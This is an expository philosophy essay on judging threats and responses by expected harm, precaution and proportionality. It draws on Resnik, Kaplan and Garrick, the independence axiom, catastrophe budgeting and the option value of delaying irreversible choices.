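# Expected Harm, Precaution and Proportionality in Judging Threats and Responses

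## Expected harm and the questions asked of it

Expected harm measures how bad a danger is by multiplying the severity of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. This puts rare disasters and common accidents on one scale, which helps anyone with a limited budget for preventing both. It is more contentious to claim that expected harm alone determines how serious a threat is and how large a response it justifies. Critics point to irreversible losses, catastrophes that would end a whole society, cases in which nobody knows the probabilities, and the people whom a response would itself harm.

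Much of the vocabulary of this dispute comes from other fields. Swedish and German legal theorists developed the idea of precaution in environmental regulation in the 1970s, as the bioethicist David Resnik recounts in *Decision-Making Under Scientific and Moral Uncertainty*. Proportionality comes from law, where courts ask whether a public measure's burdens are too great for the good it does, and from the ethics of self-defence, where the question is how much harm a defender may do to an attacker.

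### Threats, responses and the sum

A threat is a possible future harm that someone could act to prevent or reduce, such as a flood, an epidemic or an armed attack. A response is whatever people do about a threat. Responses have drawbacks, risks and victims of their own. A dam floods a valley, and a ban on a chemical ends any benefits the chemical provided.

Suppose that a threat could turn out in *n* different ways, no two of which can happen together. Write *h* for the harm in each case and *p* for its probability if nobody responds. Then:

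$$\text{expected harm} = p_1h_1 + p_2h_2 + \dots + p_nh_n$$

If a river has a 10% chance of a flood that kills 20 people and a 1% chance of one that kills 500, its expected harm is 2 + 5 = 7 deaths. Severity is often measured in deaths, but other measures give different sums.

Mathematicians have calculated such averages since the 17th century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the practice of calling the result "risk" entered risk analysis only with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an American assessment of accidents at nuclear power stations, and this is now the word's standard technical meaning in many disciplines. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that professional risk analysts often go further and treat the product of probability and disvalue as a numerical measure of severity. In their profession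 the expected-harm view is close to a definition, though Hansson thinks it far from obvious that this definition captures everything essential.

"Probability" can mean a frequency, such as the share of valves of a certain type that fail in a year, or a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguished the two and then connected them using a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you have that a blind draw will produce a coupon numbered 632 or lower. People can also use this scale for events that happen only once, which matters for the largest threats. The probability of human extinction can't be calculated from a frequency, because there are no past cases to count.

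Suppose one threat is certain to kill 8,000 people unless someone acts, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion, roughly everyone alive.

- First threat: 1 × 8,000 = 8,000 expected deaths.
- Second threat: 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths.

The two sums are equal, but the prospects they describe are very different. The first threat will kill 8,000 people. The second will kill either nobody or everybody, and 8,000 is the average of those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The example also counts only people who are now alive. Including the future lives that extinction would prevent makes the second threat's expected harm larger.

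Kaplan and Garrick found the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading and preferred "probability *and* consequence", because multiplication equates an unlikely large loss with a likely small one, which they thought "clearly not the same thing at all". They defined risk as a list of things that could happen, with the likelihood of each and the damage it would do. An analyst can use the list to draw a curve showing, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much.

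For the first threat, the curve stays at a probability of 1 up to 8,000 deaths, then drops to zero. For the second, it stays at one in a million up to 8 billion deaths. The area under each curve is the expected harm, which is 8,000 deaths in both cases, but the curves have very different shapes. Analysts still describe risk this way. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes it by the probability distribution of the outcomes. This does not refute the expected-harm view, because Kaplan and Garrick were arguing about how to describe a risk. A defender of the view can agree that the curves differ and still hold that only the area under them matters to how serious the threat is.

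### Two claims in one view

The expected-harm view combines a claim about threats with a claim about responses:

1. Threats with equal expected harm are equally serious.
2. A response is justified exactly when it averts more expected harm than it causes.

A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone might accept the first claim and agree that the two threats above are equally serious, but reject the second and refuse to kill a bystander to remove either threat, regardless of the expected harm. Someone else might use "serious" to mean how bad the worst outcome would be, and so call the threat of extinction more serious, but still decide what to do about it purely by expected harm.

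The second claim is also easy to misread as saying that big threats justify big responses. It doesn't. Let *E* be the expected harm of a threat if nobody acts, *E′* the expected harm that remains after a response, and *c* the expected harm that the response itself causes. On the second claim, the response is justified exactly when

$$E - E' > c$$

The harm that a response can justifiably cause depends on how much expected harm it averts. Suppose that a measure cuts the one-in-a-million threat by a tenth, lowering the chance of extinction from 10 in ten million to 9 in ten million. Expected harm falls from 8,000 deaths to 7,200, so the measure averts 800 expected deaths. It is justified if it causes fewer than 800 and unjustified if it causes more. The threat's full 8,000 is only an upper limit, since averting that many would require removing the threat completely. A smaller threat, with an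 expected harm of 1,000 deaths, would justify a more harmful response than this one if the response removed the threat completely. A threat that nobody can reduce justifies no harmful response, however large the threat is.

The 800 is an average too. The measure has one chance in ten million of making the difference between extinction and survival, and 8 billion divided by ten million is 800. Suppose the measure is also certain to kill 500 people. On the second claim it is still justified, because 800 is more than 500, even though the threat would almost certainly have come to nothing without it. Some readers will find this acceptable, given what is at stake, and others will think something has gone wrong. If something has, the problem might be the tiny probability or the killing, which are separate objections.

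The second claim has two gaps that its defenders have to fill. First, it needs a common unit of harm. Comparing deaths with deaths is easy, but most responses cost money, restrict freedom or forgo benefits, so the comparison requires an exchange rate between these and lives. Resnik notes that people may disagree about such values, or may doubt that a common measure exists at all. Second, the claim compares a response only with doing nothing. If two measures each avert 800 expected deaths, but one causes 10 deaths and the other 700, both pass. Ruling out the second measure requires comparing the available responses with each other, and the obvious rule is to choose whichever leaves the least expected harm overall.

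### Resnik's serious and plausible threats

Resnik, who works at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, has defended a different way of judging threats since the early 2000s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he holds that people should respond reasonably to any threat that is plausible and serious. He judges seriousness by the threat's potential for harm and whether the damage is reversible, not by its probability.

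Plausibility is a separate test, which a threat passes if scientific arguments support it. For example, the hypothesis that something is dangerous might fit what scientists already know, explain the observations well, or resemble a danger that turned out to be real. In his later lecture slides, Resnik requires less evidence than confirmation would, and counts a threat as plausible if it is at least consistent with established facts and theories. On his account, people may accept a threat as plausible while thinking it almost impossible that it will happen, so plausibility is not the same as low probability.

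On this account, the second threat in the example is more serious than the first. Both would do irreversible harm, since nobody can bring back the dead, but the second could do a million times as much. Its one-in-a-million probability does not make it less serious, which contradicts the first claim of the expected-harm view.

It does not follow that Resnik would spend more on the second threat. His principle calls for *reasonable* measures, and his slides list four tests of reasonableness:

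- **Proportionality:** the measure balances benefits and risks proportionally.
- **Fairness:** it distributes them fairly, through a fair procedure.
- **Epistemic responsibility:** it rests on the best available evidence.
- **Consistency:** it has a consistent rationale.

An earlier version of the list also included cost-effectiveness and a realistic attitude to the threat. Several of these tests could reintroduce likelihood, though without a numerical estimate.

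In one of Resnik's cases, a 50-year-old man who drinks well water is deciding whether to have his blood tested for PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals that he has read can raise the risk of several cancers. Firefighters used PFAS two miles away three months ago. The harm is serious and the threat is plausible, so the principle applies. But a certified test costs about $600, which he can't afford, almost everyone has some PFAS in their blood, and no treatment lowers the level. However, a high reading might lead him to find the source and switch to bottled water. Resnik weighs these points without calculating expected harm. He also allows that the tests of reasonableness may conflict, and that two or more choices may be equally reasonable. This is a weakness of the approach, since two careful people could apply it to the same facts and reach different conclusions, whereas a calculation gives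 a definite answer if someone can supply the numbers.

Resnik's texts differ on how far the precautionary principle competes with expected harm. His *The precautionary principle and medical decision making* (2004) presents the principle as an alternative to approaches that apply expected utility theory, which weights good and bad outcomes by their probabilities. His later slides reserve the principle for cases that lack accurate and precise probabilities or involve deep moral disagreement, and use expected utility where both kinds of uncertainty are low. Expected utility might then apply to an exact chance of one in a million, if such a figure were really available.

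### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists have names for these differences in what people know. A decision is under *risk* when the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. It is under *uncertainty* when the outcomes are known but the probabilities are missing or imprecise. It is under *ignorance* when the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. These definitions come from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but usage varies. Resnik and some other writers use "ignorance" for decisions with no probabilities at all, which count as uncertainty under the definitions above.

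A medical example from Resnik, with simplified figures, illustrates a decision under risk. A man in his sixties has prostate cancer. Surgery gives him 14 more years whether or not the tumour is aggressive. If he leaves it alone and has regular checks, he can expect 15 years with a non-aggressive tumour but only 1 year with an aggressive one. Given a 15% chance that the tumour is aggressive, regular checks give him an average of 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 15 = 12.9 years, so surgery is better on average.

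The operation and the checks have equal expected harm when the chance is 1 in 14, or about 7%. Below that figure, the checks have the lower expected harm. So if the doctor can say only that the chance is between 2% and 20%, the decision is under uncertainty and the calculation does not settle it. If the operation might also have an effect that no doctor has yet thought of, the decision is under ignorance, and the table has no column for that effect.

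Pure cases of risk are rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds clear ones only in textbook examples with dice and coins known to be fair. Treating any other decision as one under risk simplifies it. This is often harmless, as with a machine part whose failure rate engineers have recorded for years, but an expert's estimate for a new type of part is much less reliable.

Hansson argues that how far people may simplify depends on what is at stake. He imagines checking a revolver carefully and finding it empty. He would then say that he knows it is unloaded. But if someone pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he would refuse, and refusing would not be unreasonable or inconsistent. The possibility that the revolver is loaded, which he had rightly ignored before, would now matter a great deal.

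Nobody can calculate an expected harm without probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick recommend using degrees of belief when there is too little data to establish frequencies, because they see no alternative. Resnik thinks this is dangerous because the biases in a first guess may survive later corrections.

Expected harm is even harder to estimate when some of the possible accidents are unknown. Kaplan and Garrick responded to the complaint that the accidents to fear were the ones missing from the Reactor Safety Study's list. They proposed adding an entry for everything nobody had thought of and giving it a probability like any other. They pointed out that there is some evidence for this probability, since such events have not happened yet, or they would already be on the list. But calculating expected harm also requires an estimate of how much damage the unlisted events would do, and the fact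 that they have not happened is little help with that.

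## The argument for judging threats by expected harm alone

Suppose a government can afford only one of two equally expensive safety programmes. One would rebuild a junction where 10 people are otherwise certain to die next year. The other would strengthen a dam that otherwise has a 1-in-1,000 chance of bursting next year and drowning 20,000 people. The expected harm is 10 deaths at the junction and 20 at the dam, so on the expected-harm view the government should strengthen the dam. In all likelihood, it would then be letting 10 people die to prevent a flood that would never have happened. Defenders of the view have to explain why this is still the right choice.

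### Equal lives and proportional chances

The argument starts from the premise that every life counts equally and concludes that 20,000 deaths are 2,000 times as bad as 10. This conclusion also requires that a death be neither worse nor less bad because many others die at the same time. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson finds a similar assumption overwhelmingly plausible, that curing each further person of blindness is worth as much as curing the one before, provided the patients don't interact. The assumption is less secure for a flood that would drown a whole town, because the people of a town do interact.

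The argument also needs the premise that halving a harm's probability halves its weight. If a dam has a 1-in-500 chance of bursting, and its east and west walls are equally likely to be the one that gives way, then each failure has a 1-in-1,000 chance. Both would kill the same people. Neither matters more, so each should carry half the weight of the 1-in-500 risk. A critic can deny that the weights of the two smaller risks add up to the weight of the larger one, as theories of risk-weighted utility do.

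Finally, money is limited, so weighing threats in any other way also leads to deaths. A government that always chooses road programmes over equally priced dam programmes saves 10 fewer expected lives each time. This argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that expected lives matter in the way that actual lives do. The usual reply is that the difference between expected and actual lives saved almost disappears over enough choices.

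### Thousands of separate choices

Suppose the government faces the same choice many times, with a different junction and a different dam each time. Suppose also that the dams are independent, so one bursting doesn't change the chance that another will. If the government always funds dams, 10 people die each time. If it always funds roads, the number of deaths depends on how many dams burst.

| Number of choices | Deaths if it always funds dams | Average deaths if it always funds roads | Chance that funding roads costs fewer lives |
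|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 3% |
| 50,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.003% |

Over 10,000 choices, 10 dams burst on average. Funding roads works out better only if four or fewer burst, which has a probability of about 3%. This pattern follows from the law of large numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that, as the number of trials grows, the average result per trial becomes overwhelmingly likely to lie close to the expected value. The gap between the two policies' average totals grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the typical size of chance deviations grows only with its square root.

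Nobody faces the same choice 10,000 times, but the philosopher Michael Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that the choices need not be alike. In his main example, a disease has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving them all, and another is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the certain 400. Yet if health agencies faced 100 independent choices like this, always taking the gamble would have only a 2.8% chance of saving fewer people than always choosing the certain option. Almost everyone, however cautious, should therefore want to maximize expected value across the whole series, even if the choices differ in their details. Zhao then argues that people should follow the policy they prefer for the series in each choice, since making an exception every time would bring about the series they like less.

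Zhao restricts the argument to choices in which no option violates a moral constraint, including constraints against imposing risks on people. So the argument supports ranking threats by expected harm, but it doesn't show that a response may harm bystanders whenever it lowers total expected harm.

The more cautious a person is, the longer the series must be. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1-in-100 chance of curing 101. If a moderately cautious person values cures by the square root of their number, the gamble becomes the better policy only after more than 2,540 repetitions. A more cautious way of valuing cures requires at least 5,060.

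### One threat that everyone shares

The argument fails when the choices are not independent. Suppose the same asteroid threatens 10,000 towns, and each town must choose between mending a junction and paying for protection against the asteroid. It has a 1-in-1,000 chance of striking, and would kill 20,000 people in each unprotected town. If every town mends its junction, the asteroid will kill either 200 million people or nobody. The chance that mending junctions leads to fewer deaths is 99.9%, however many towns there are. Zhao makes the same point with 100 bets settled by one coin toss, where anyone who would refuse a single bet would also refuse the 100 together.

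A threat to all of humanity is the extreme case. There is one population and one outcome, and if the outcome is extinction, nobody is left to make the later choices that were supposed to offset the loss. Governments also make thousands of small decisions, but these do little to help because the stakes of the large one far outweigh theirs. Zhao concedes that the argument fails when one decision's stakes far outweigh the rest, but thinks such cases are rare enough that expected value should still govern almost all decisions.

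Wilkinson thinks this concedes too much. He shows that a moderately cautious person will still depart from expected value in some decision with high enough stakes, however many ordinary choices lie ahead. His examples of rare, weighty decisions include Harry Truman's choice whether to use nuclear weapons against Japan. Two theories that agree about everyday matters still differ importantly if they disagree when the stakes are highest. This seems right, and it means the long-run argument is strong for road accidents and most industrial hazards but weak for the largest threats.

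In *Why Maximize Expected Value?* (2007), the essayist Brian Tomasik defends the expected-value rule even for a choice that will never be repeated. He imagines a universe in which 2 million people are about to be tortured and a single bystander can press one of two buttons, once. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of sparing them all, and the second is certain to spare exactly one. Tomasik would press the first, and is willing to treat the expected-value rule as a basic intuition that needs no further support.

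### Expected utility and the independence axiom

Decision theorists have an argument that doesn't depend on the long run, but its conclusion is about expected *utility*, which is easy to confuse with expected harm. Expected harm is an average of amounts of something in the world, such as deaths or dollars. Expected utility is an average of numbers that measure how strongly someone prefers each outcome. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli showed in 1738 why the two differ. A ticket with a 50% chance of winning 20,000 ducats has an expected value of 10,000 ducats. It would be sensible for a rich man to buy it for 9,000, but not for a pauper, because extra money is worth less to people who already have plenty.

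John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known version of the argument in 1944. They proposed four axioms for rational preferences:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, you prefer one or are indifferent.
- Transitivity: if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, you prefer X to Z.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a gamble that gives X or Z to one that gives Y or Z with the same probabilities.

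In symbols, independence requires that for any prospect *Z* and any probability *p* above zero,

$$X \succ Y \iff pX + (1-p)Z \;\succ\; pY + (1-p)Z$$

where ≻ means "is preferred to". Suppose you would rather fund the dam than the road, and you then learn that parliament has a 50% chance of cancelling both programmes. If it cancels them, your choice makes no difference. If it doesn't, you are back where you started. The chance of cancellation therefore gives you no reason to switch to the road.

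The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On expected utility, part 2*, defends the independence axiom by arguing that people who violate it can end up paying for nothing. Suppose you hold a ticket that saves 15 people if two coins both land heads. You would rather have a ticket that saves 5 if the first coin lands heads, so you pay a dollar to swap. The first coin lands heads, and your new ticket is now certain to save 5. But now you prefer a coin toss to save 15 over saving 5 for certain, so you pay another dollar to swap back. You have spent two dollars and hold the ticket you started with. Someone whose preferences obeyed independence would not have switched back and forth.

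Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. The axioms are open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions completeness, for instance, by asking whether a person must be able to compare teaching two more people to read with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. But even someone who accepts every axiom doesn't have to count harm in deaths, because the utilities in the theorem are derived from that person's own preferences between gambles.

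For example, suppose three people are asked what chance of a flood that kills 20,000 would be exactly as bad as 10 certain deaths. Anna answers 1 in 2,000, which means she counts every death equally. Ben answers 1 in 10,000, so he regards the flood as 10,000 times as bad as the 10 deaths. Carla answers 1 in 100, so she regards it as only 100 times as bad. The dam's actual chance of bursting is 1 in 1,000, so Anna and Ben will fund the dam and Carla will fund the road. All three can satisfy every axiom, but only Anna holds the expected-harm view.

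Carlsmith's argument, which moves from saving one person for certain to a 1-in-128 chance of saving 128, needs a similar extra premise, that you are always indifferent between saving some number of people and a coin toss to save twice as many. Seven tosses in a row then take you from one prospect to the other, with the independence axiom linking the steps. The indifference at each step is a judgement about the value of lives and doesn't follow from the axioms. If that indifference holds for numbers of any size, the same reasoning leads to fanaticism.

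A person who dislikes risk could have a reason to choose either programme. The road programme looks safe if you consider the lives it saves, because it is certain to save 10 people. But it also leaves a chance of 20,000 deaths, whereas the dam programme limits the toll to 10, so the road programme is the riskier choice if you consider total deaths.

### Counting the deaths one at a time

To get from expected utility to expected harm, a defender must show that Anna is right to count deaths equally. Tomasik and Carlsmith both do this by asking what the people in danger would want. Suppose the 20,000 people who live below the dam also use the junction, and nobody knows which 10 of them will die there. Each has a 1-in-2,000 chance of dying at the junction and a 1-in-1,000 chance of drowning. Everyone who wants the best chance of survival will vote to deal with the dam. Tomasik proves the general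 result that if *N* people need equal help and *T* of them, chosen at random, will get it, each person's chance of getting it is the expected value of *T* divided by *N*, however widely *T* varies.

This argument works for a threat that comes only once. But it depends on nobody knowing who will die, because 10 people who knew they were going to die at the junction would vote for the road. Carlsmith doubts that such knowledge should matter. If it did, he points out, everyone should be willing to pay to stop the government from learning the names.

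Another of Carlsmith's arguments, adapted to the dam, uses an urn with 1,000 numbered balls. Someone draws one ball, and all 20,000 people die if it is ball 1. If one of them, Bob, would instead die if ball 2 were drawn, his chance of dying is the same, so the threat seems no better or worse. Moving others to different balls, one at a time, until each ball has exactly 20 people turns the threat into 20 certain deaths, which is plainly worse than 10. If no move made the threat better or worse, the original threat was also worse than 10 certain deaths.

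A critic can accept that no move changes anyone's risk and still object that, together, the moves replace a chance that the whole town is wiped out with a certainty that 20 people die and the town survives. Someone who thinks that losing a whole community is worse than the deaths alone will say that this is an improvement. That person disagrees with the expected-harm view, but would be even more willing to fund the dam than someone who holds it.

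### What governments would spend

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024) applies this kind of reasoning to public budgets. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and takes most of its probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He estimates the risk of one over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Shulman and Thornley combine these into a risk of global catastrophe of at least 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade. On these figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

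They then propose a set of measures, including better protective equipment, early detection of new pathogens, arms-control work and research on AI safety. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To compare lives with dollars, they use the "value of a statistical life", which economists estimate from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure is $11.8 million, and the lowest in its range is about $7 million. With the lowest figure, the calculation runs as follows:

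- A reduction of 0.1 points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, these are worth about $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, that becomes $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost, even though the estimate leaves out foreigners and almost all future generations. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

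The weakest number is the 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence, and they judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. On their most conservative assumptions, the programme breaks even at about 1 in 1,600, so a reader somewhat more pessimistic about the measures could reject it. Their case for the pandemic measures is firmer because it can draw on the historical record. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, and by one estimate COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the annual risk by 0.2 points would then be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Birch, object to settling questions of precaution by cost-benefit analysis at all.

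Shulman and Thornley avoid the argument that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good future lives. Governments that acted on it, they argue, would have to accept extreme costs for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They might pay researchers to abandon slightly risky technologies, build sealed underground colonies, and raise taxes while cutting pensions and medical care. Voters would not put up with this, so no democratic government could keep such a policy in place. This argument weighs costs and benefits by the same rule as their own, but it would require much greater sacrifices because it counts so many more lives.

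Ord replied in an online discussion of the chapter that concern for the far future need not lead to such extremes. He argued that valuing people equally regardless of when they live doesn't require vast sacrifices, any more than valuing them equally regardless of where they were born does. An ethical theory can limit what it demands of people, and especially what it lets governments force on them for the benefit of others. Ord's own proposal was modest. He estimated that the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its annual output on existential risks, and suggested increasing that at least a hundredfold, with 1% of output as a possible long-term target.

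One of the chapter's co-authors replied that they had meant only the best-known argument, which starts from the size of the future population. Other arguments for protecting the future might avoid the problem, but they don't establish how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars to be worth government funding. Ord avoids the extreme conclusion by limiting the sacrifices that a large expected harm can justify, and so gives up the claim that expected harm alone determines how large a response may be. Unlike cost-benefit analysis, however, such a limit doesn't produce a budget.

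### Expected value in place of precaution

Tomasik (2005), in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, argues that expected value should replace the precautionary principle, at least in its popular form, under which people assume the worst until someone proves otherwise. He imagines two new pesticides, each tested in one preliminary study. Pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer, while pesticide B shows no sign of it. Because neither result is certain, regulators following the popular principle would have to treat both as serious carcinogens and spend as much on controlling B as on controlling A. Tomasik thinks it is more useful to assign A a 0.9 probability of being carcinogenic and B a 0.4 probability.

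The principle can also block improvements. Bleaching paper with chlorine produces dioxin, which the US Environmental Protection Agency described in 1985 as the most potent carcinogen ever tested in laboratory animals. Suppose a new bleach is as cheap and effective, but nobody has studied its by-products. They are very unlikely to be as dangerous as dioxin, so paper mills should switch. But a rule that requires mills to assume the worst about the new bleach gives them no reason to switch.

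Tomasik admits that his probabilities are "inexact and somewhat arbitrary", but thinks setting them all at 1 is even more arbitrary. This is a good reply to the worst-case rule, but it doesn't show that regulators need numbers. They can see from the studies alone that A deserves more attention than B. They need numbers to decide how much more to spend on A, or whether to ban it. The pesticide example also doesn't count against Resnik's version of the principle, which requires only reasonable measures, because it is reasonable to respond more strongly to stronger evidence.

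Tomasik still favours great caution with unprecedented technologies, on expected-value grounds. His example is molecular nanotechnology. If it works, people could use it for billions of years, so a delay would forgo little of the benefit, whereas a disaster could cause endless suffering. His one reservation is that reckless developers may overtake careful ones who move too slowly. His conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that delay does little harm. Shulman and Thornley point out that very cautious regulation could deprive people alive today of cures for diseases, and the expected-value calculation should include those losses too.

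## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Delaying a new technology deprives people of any benefits it would have brought in the meantime, but it also gives them time to learn about it. That time is most valuable when a mistake would be permanent. Some official versions of the precautionary principle therefore single out permanent damage. The version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage", and Resnik counts reversibility as part of a threat's seriousness. The expected-harm formula includes only the severity and probability of each outcome, so it omits permanence unless severity already covers it.

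### What "irreversible" can mean

The word covers at least three different things:

- A loss may be impossible to undo, as death is.
- It may be possible to undo but very expensive, like heavy pollution of the soil under a factory.
- It may be the loss of something that nothing else can replace, such as an ancient forest.

Some things that are irreversibly lost can still be replaced. A burned banknote cannot be recovered, for example, but another note does just as well. Restoring something, however, may not replace what people valued in it. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of a wild river that people value for its origins and history. For them, an artificial watercourse would not be an adequate substitute.

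Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, divided the senses of irreversibility differently, into thermodynamic, medical and economic ones, and asked whether each only describes a change or also partly judges it. Scientists often don't say which sense they mean. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 scientific articles that relied on the idea. About three quarters did not define it, though more than a quarter warned against some outcome or stressed its urgency.

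Even a clear definition of irreversibility usually needs a timescale. Buhr and colleagues quote two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Its fifth report calls a change irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. Its sixth compares the recovery time with the timescale of interest. Suppose a glacier retreats over 50 years and would need 400 to grow back. The retreat is irreversible under the older definition. Under the newer one, it is irreversible for a city planning a century ahead, but not for someone concerned with the next 1,000 years.

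Waiting does not reverse extinction, though some people hope that technology eventually will. Pols and Romijn (2017) argue that the reversibility of most other harms is a matter of degree, and they apply their argument to biofuel producers acquiring land in Tanzania. Of two similar harms, the one that is harder to reverse is worse.

Sunstein accepts the objection that, in a sense, everything is irreversible because time doesn't run backwards. If someone plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, they can't get the afternoon back. But he points out that whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how narrowly people describe it. A government can't change the fact that it built a road in May, but it can remove the road later. Some permanent changes, such as losing a wisdom tooth, are also too minor to call for a special principle. Environmentalists worry about large changes for the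 worse that last more or less forever.

This answer makes irreversibility look like one aspect of how bad a harm is. Pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill and from which they recover, and an expected-harm analysis can reflect this by assigning a larger number to the deaths. *Irreversible loss* (Spiekermann 2022) offers three reasons for avoiding some permanent losses. Two of them also affect how much a loss matters, since people have reasons to care about the preservation of some goods beyond their own lifetimes and may have duties to future generations. The third is that it is prudent to keep options open when the future is uncertain. This reason concerns what people might learn later, and it changes how the calculation should be done.

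### The forest and the medicine

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) gave economists a way to value keeping options open. Its example is a decision by authorities whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers, when felling it would be effectively permanent.

Suppose that felling a forest yields timber worth 60, while keeping it gives researchers an even chance of finding a medicine worth 100 and otherwise yields nothing. If the authorities must make a permanent choice now, they should fell the forest, because keeping it is worth only 50 on average. But if they can wait until the researchers have finished, they will get 100 if there is a medicine and can still fell the forest for 60 if there isn't. Waiting is then worth 80 on average, so they should keep the forest for now.

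| Plan | If there is a medicine | If there is none | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Keep for good | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Keep until the answer is known | 100 | 60 | 80 |

Waiting gives the authorities the better result in both cases. It is worth 80, which is 20 more than felling now, so the chance to learn is worth 20. Write *p* for the probability of a medicine, *M* for its value and *F* for the value of the timber. As long as *M* is larger than *F*,

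$$\text{value of waiting} = pM + (1-p)F - F = p(M-F)$$

With the numbers above, this is 0.5 × 40 = 20. If the delay costs more than that, perhaps because the timber is losing value or the loggers need the work, the authorities should fell the forest now.

Sunstein quotes Fisher's later statement of the conditions for this extra value: the costs and benefits must be uncertain, time must offer some prospect of reducing the uncertainty, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible. In the forest example, waiting has no extra value if any of these is missing. If nobody is going to study the forest, the authorities learn nothing by waiting. If a botanical garden can grow the same plants, they can fell the forest at once and still get the medicine. The research must also be able to change the decision. If the medicine would be worth only 55, the authorities would fell the forest whatever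 the researchers found, so waiting would be pointless.

The value of waiting also depends on how reliable the information is. Suppose the researchers' verdict is right only four times out of five. After a favourable verdict, keeping the forest is worth 80 on average, and after an unfavourable one the authorities fell it for 60. The two verdicts are equally likely, so waiting is now worth 70, and the chance to learn is worth 10 instead of 20.

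All of this is consistent with the expected-harm view. Arrow and Fisher didn't assume that the authorities dislike risk, and every figure in the table's last column is an ordinary average. (Economists often call their measure "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older notion of option value that depends on risk aversion.) The comparison of 60 with 50 went wrong because it left out the plan of waiting and then deciding. Someone who judges responses by expected harm should compare whole plans, including those that depend on what people find out later.

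This makes the calculation harder, because the authorities need a probability that the research will succeed as well as a probability that the medicine exists. The forest might also contain something that nobody has thought to look for, which is a further reason to keep it, though nobody can say how strong a reason.

A plan to start now and review later also assumes that the authorities will act on what they learn. Judge Stephen Breyer doubted this in a 1989 case under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires American agencies to study environmental effects before they act. As Sunstein explains Breyer's point, officials may give up a project that has barely begun, but they are reluctant to tear down one that is almost finished. A half-built road through a forest is reversible in principle, but the officials who started it may never seriously consider stopping. An analyst who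 assumes that they will reconsider overestimates the value of the plan.

### Sunstein's principle

Sunstein builds these ideas into his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, which is separate from his principle for catastrophes. Under this principle, regulators should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open when they face a possible irreversible loss and are unsure how likely or how large it is. He compares this to buying a financial option. An investor might buy land with gold under it, even though mining would cost too much today, in order to be able to mine if the cost falls. His later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), describes the principle as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in.

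His main example is climate change. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that waits for better evidence may get it too late. The judge Richard Posner argued that modest cuts in emissions now would give governments the option to slow or stop warming later at a lower cost. On this view, governments should act before they learn more, though their first actions can be limited.

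The principle is weaker than some other rules about permanent harm. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston proposed a maxim, which Buhr and colleagues discuss, that people should not disturb an ecosystem in a way they could not later put right if they wished. Taken strictly, this forbids felling the forest however unlikely the medicine is. Option value instead weighs the benefit of waiting against the losses from delay. If the chance of a medicine were only 1%, waiting would be worth 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, and the authorities should not wait if they would lose more than that by delaying. Someone who values the forest for its own sake will find that figure too low, but can correct it by including the forest's value as well as the medicine's.

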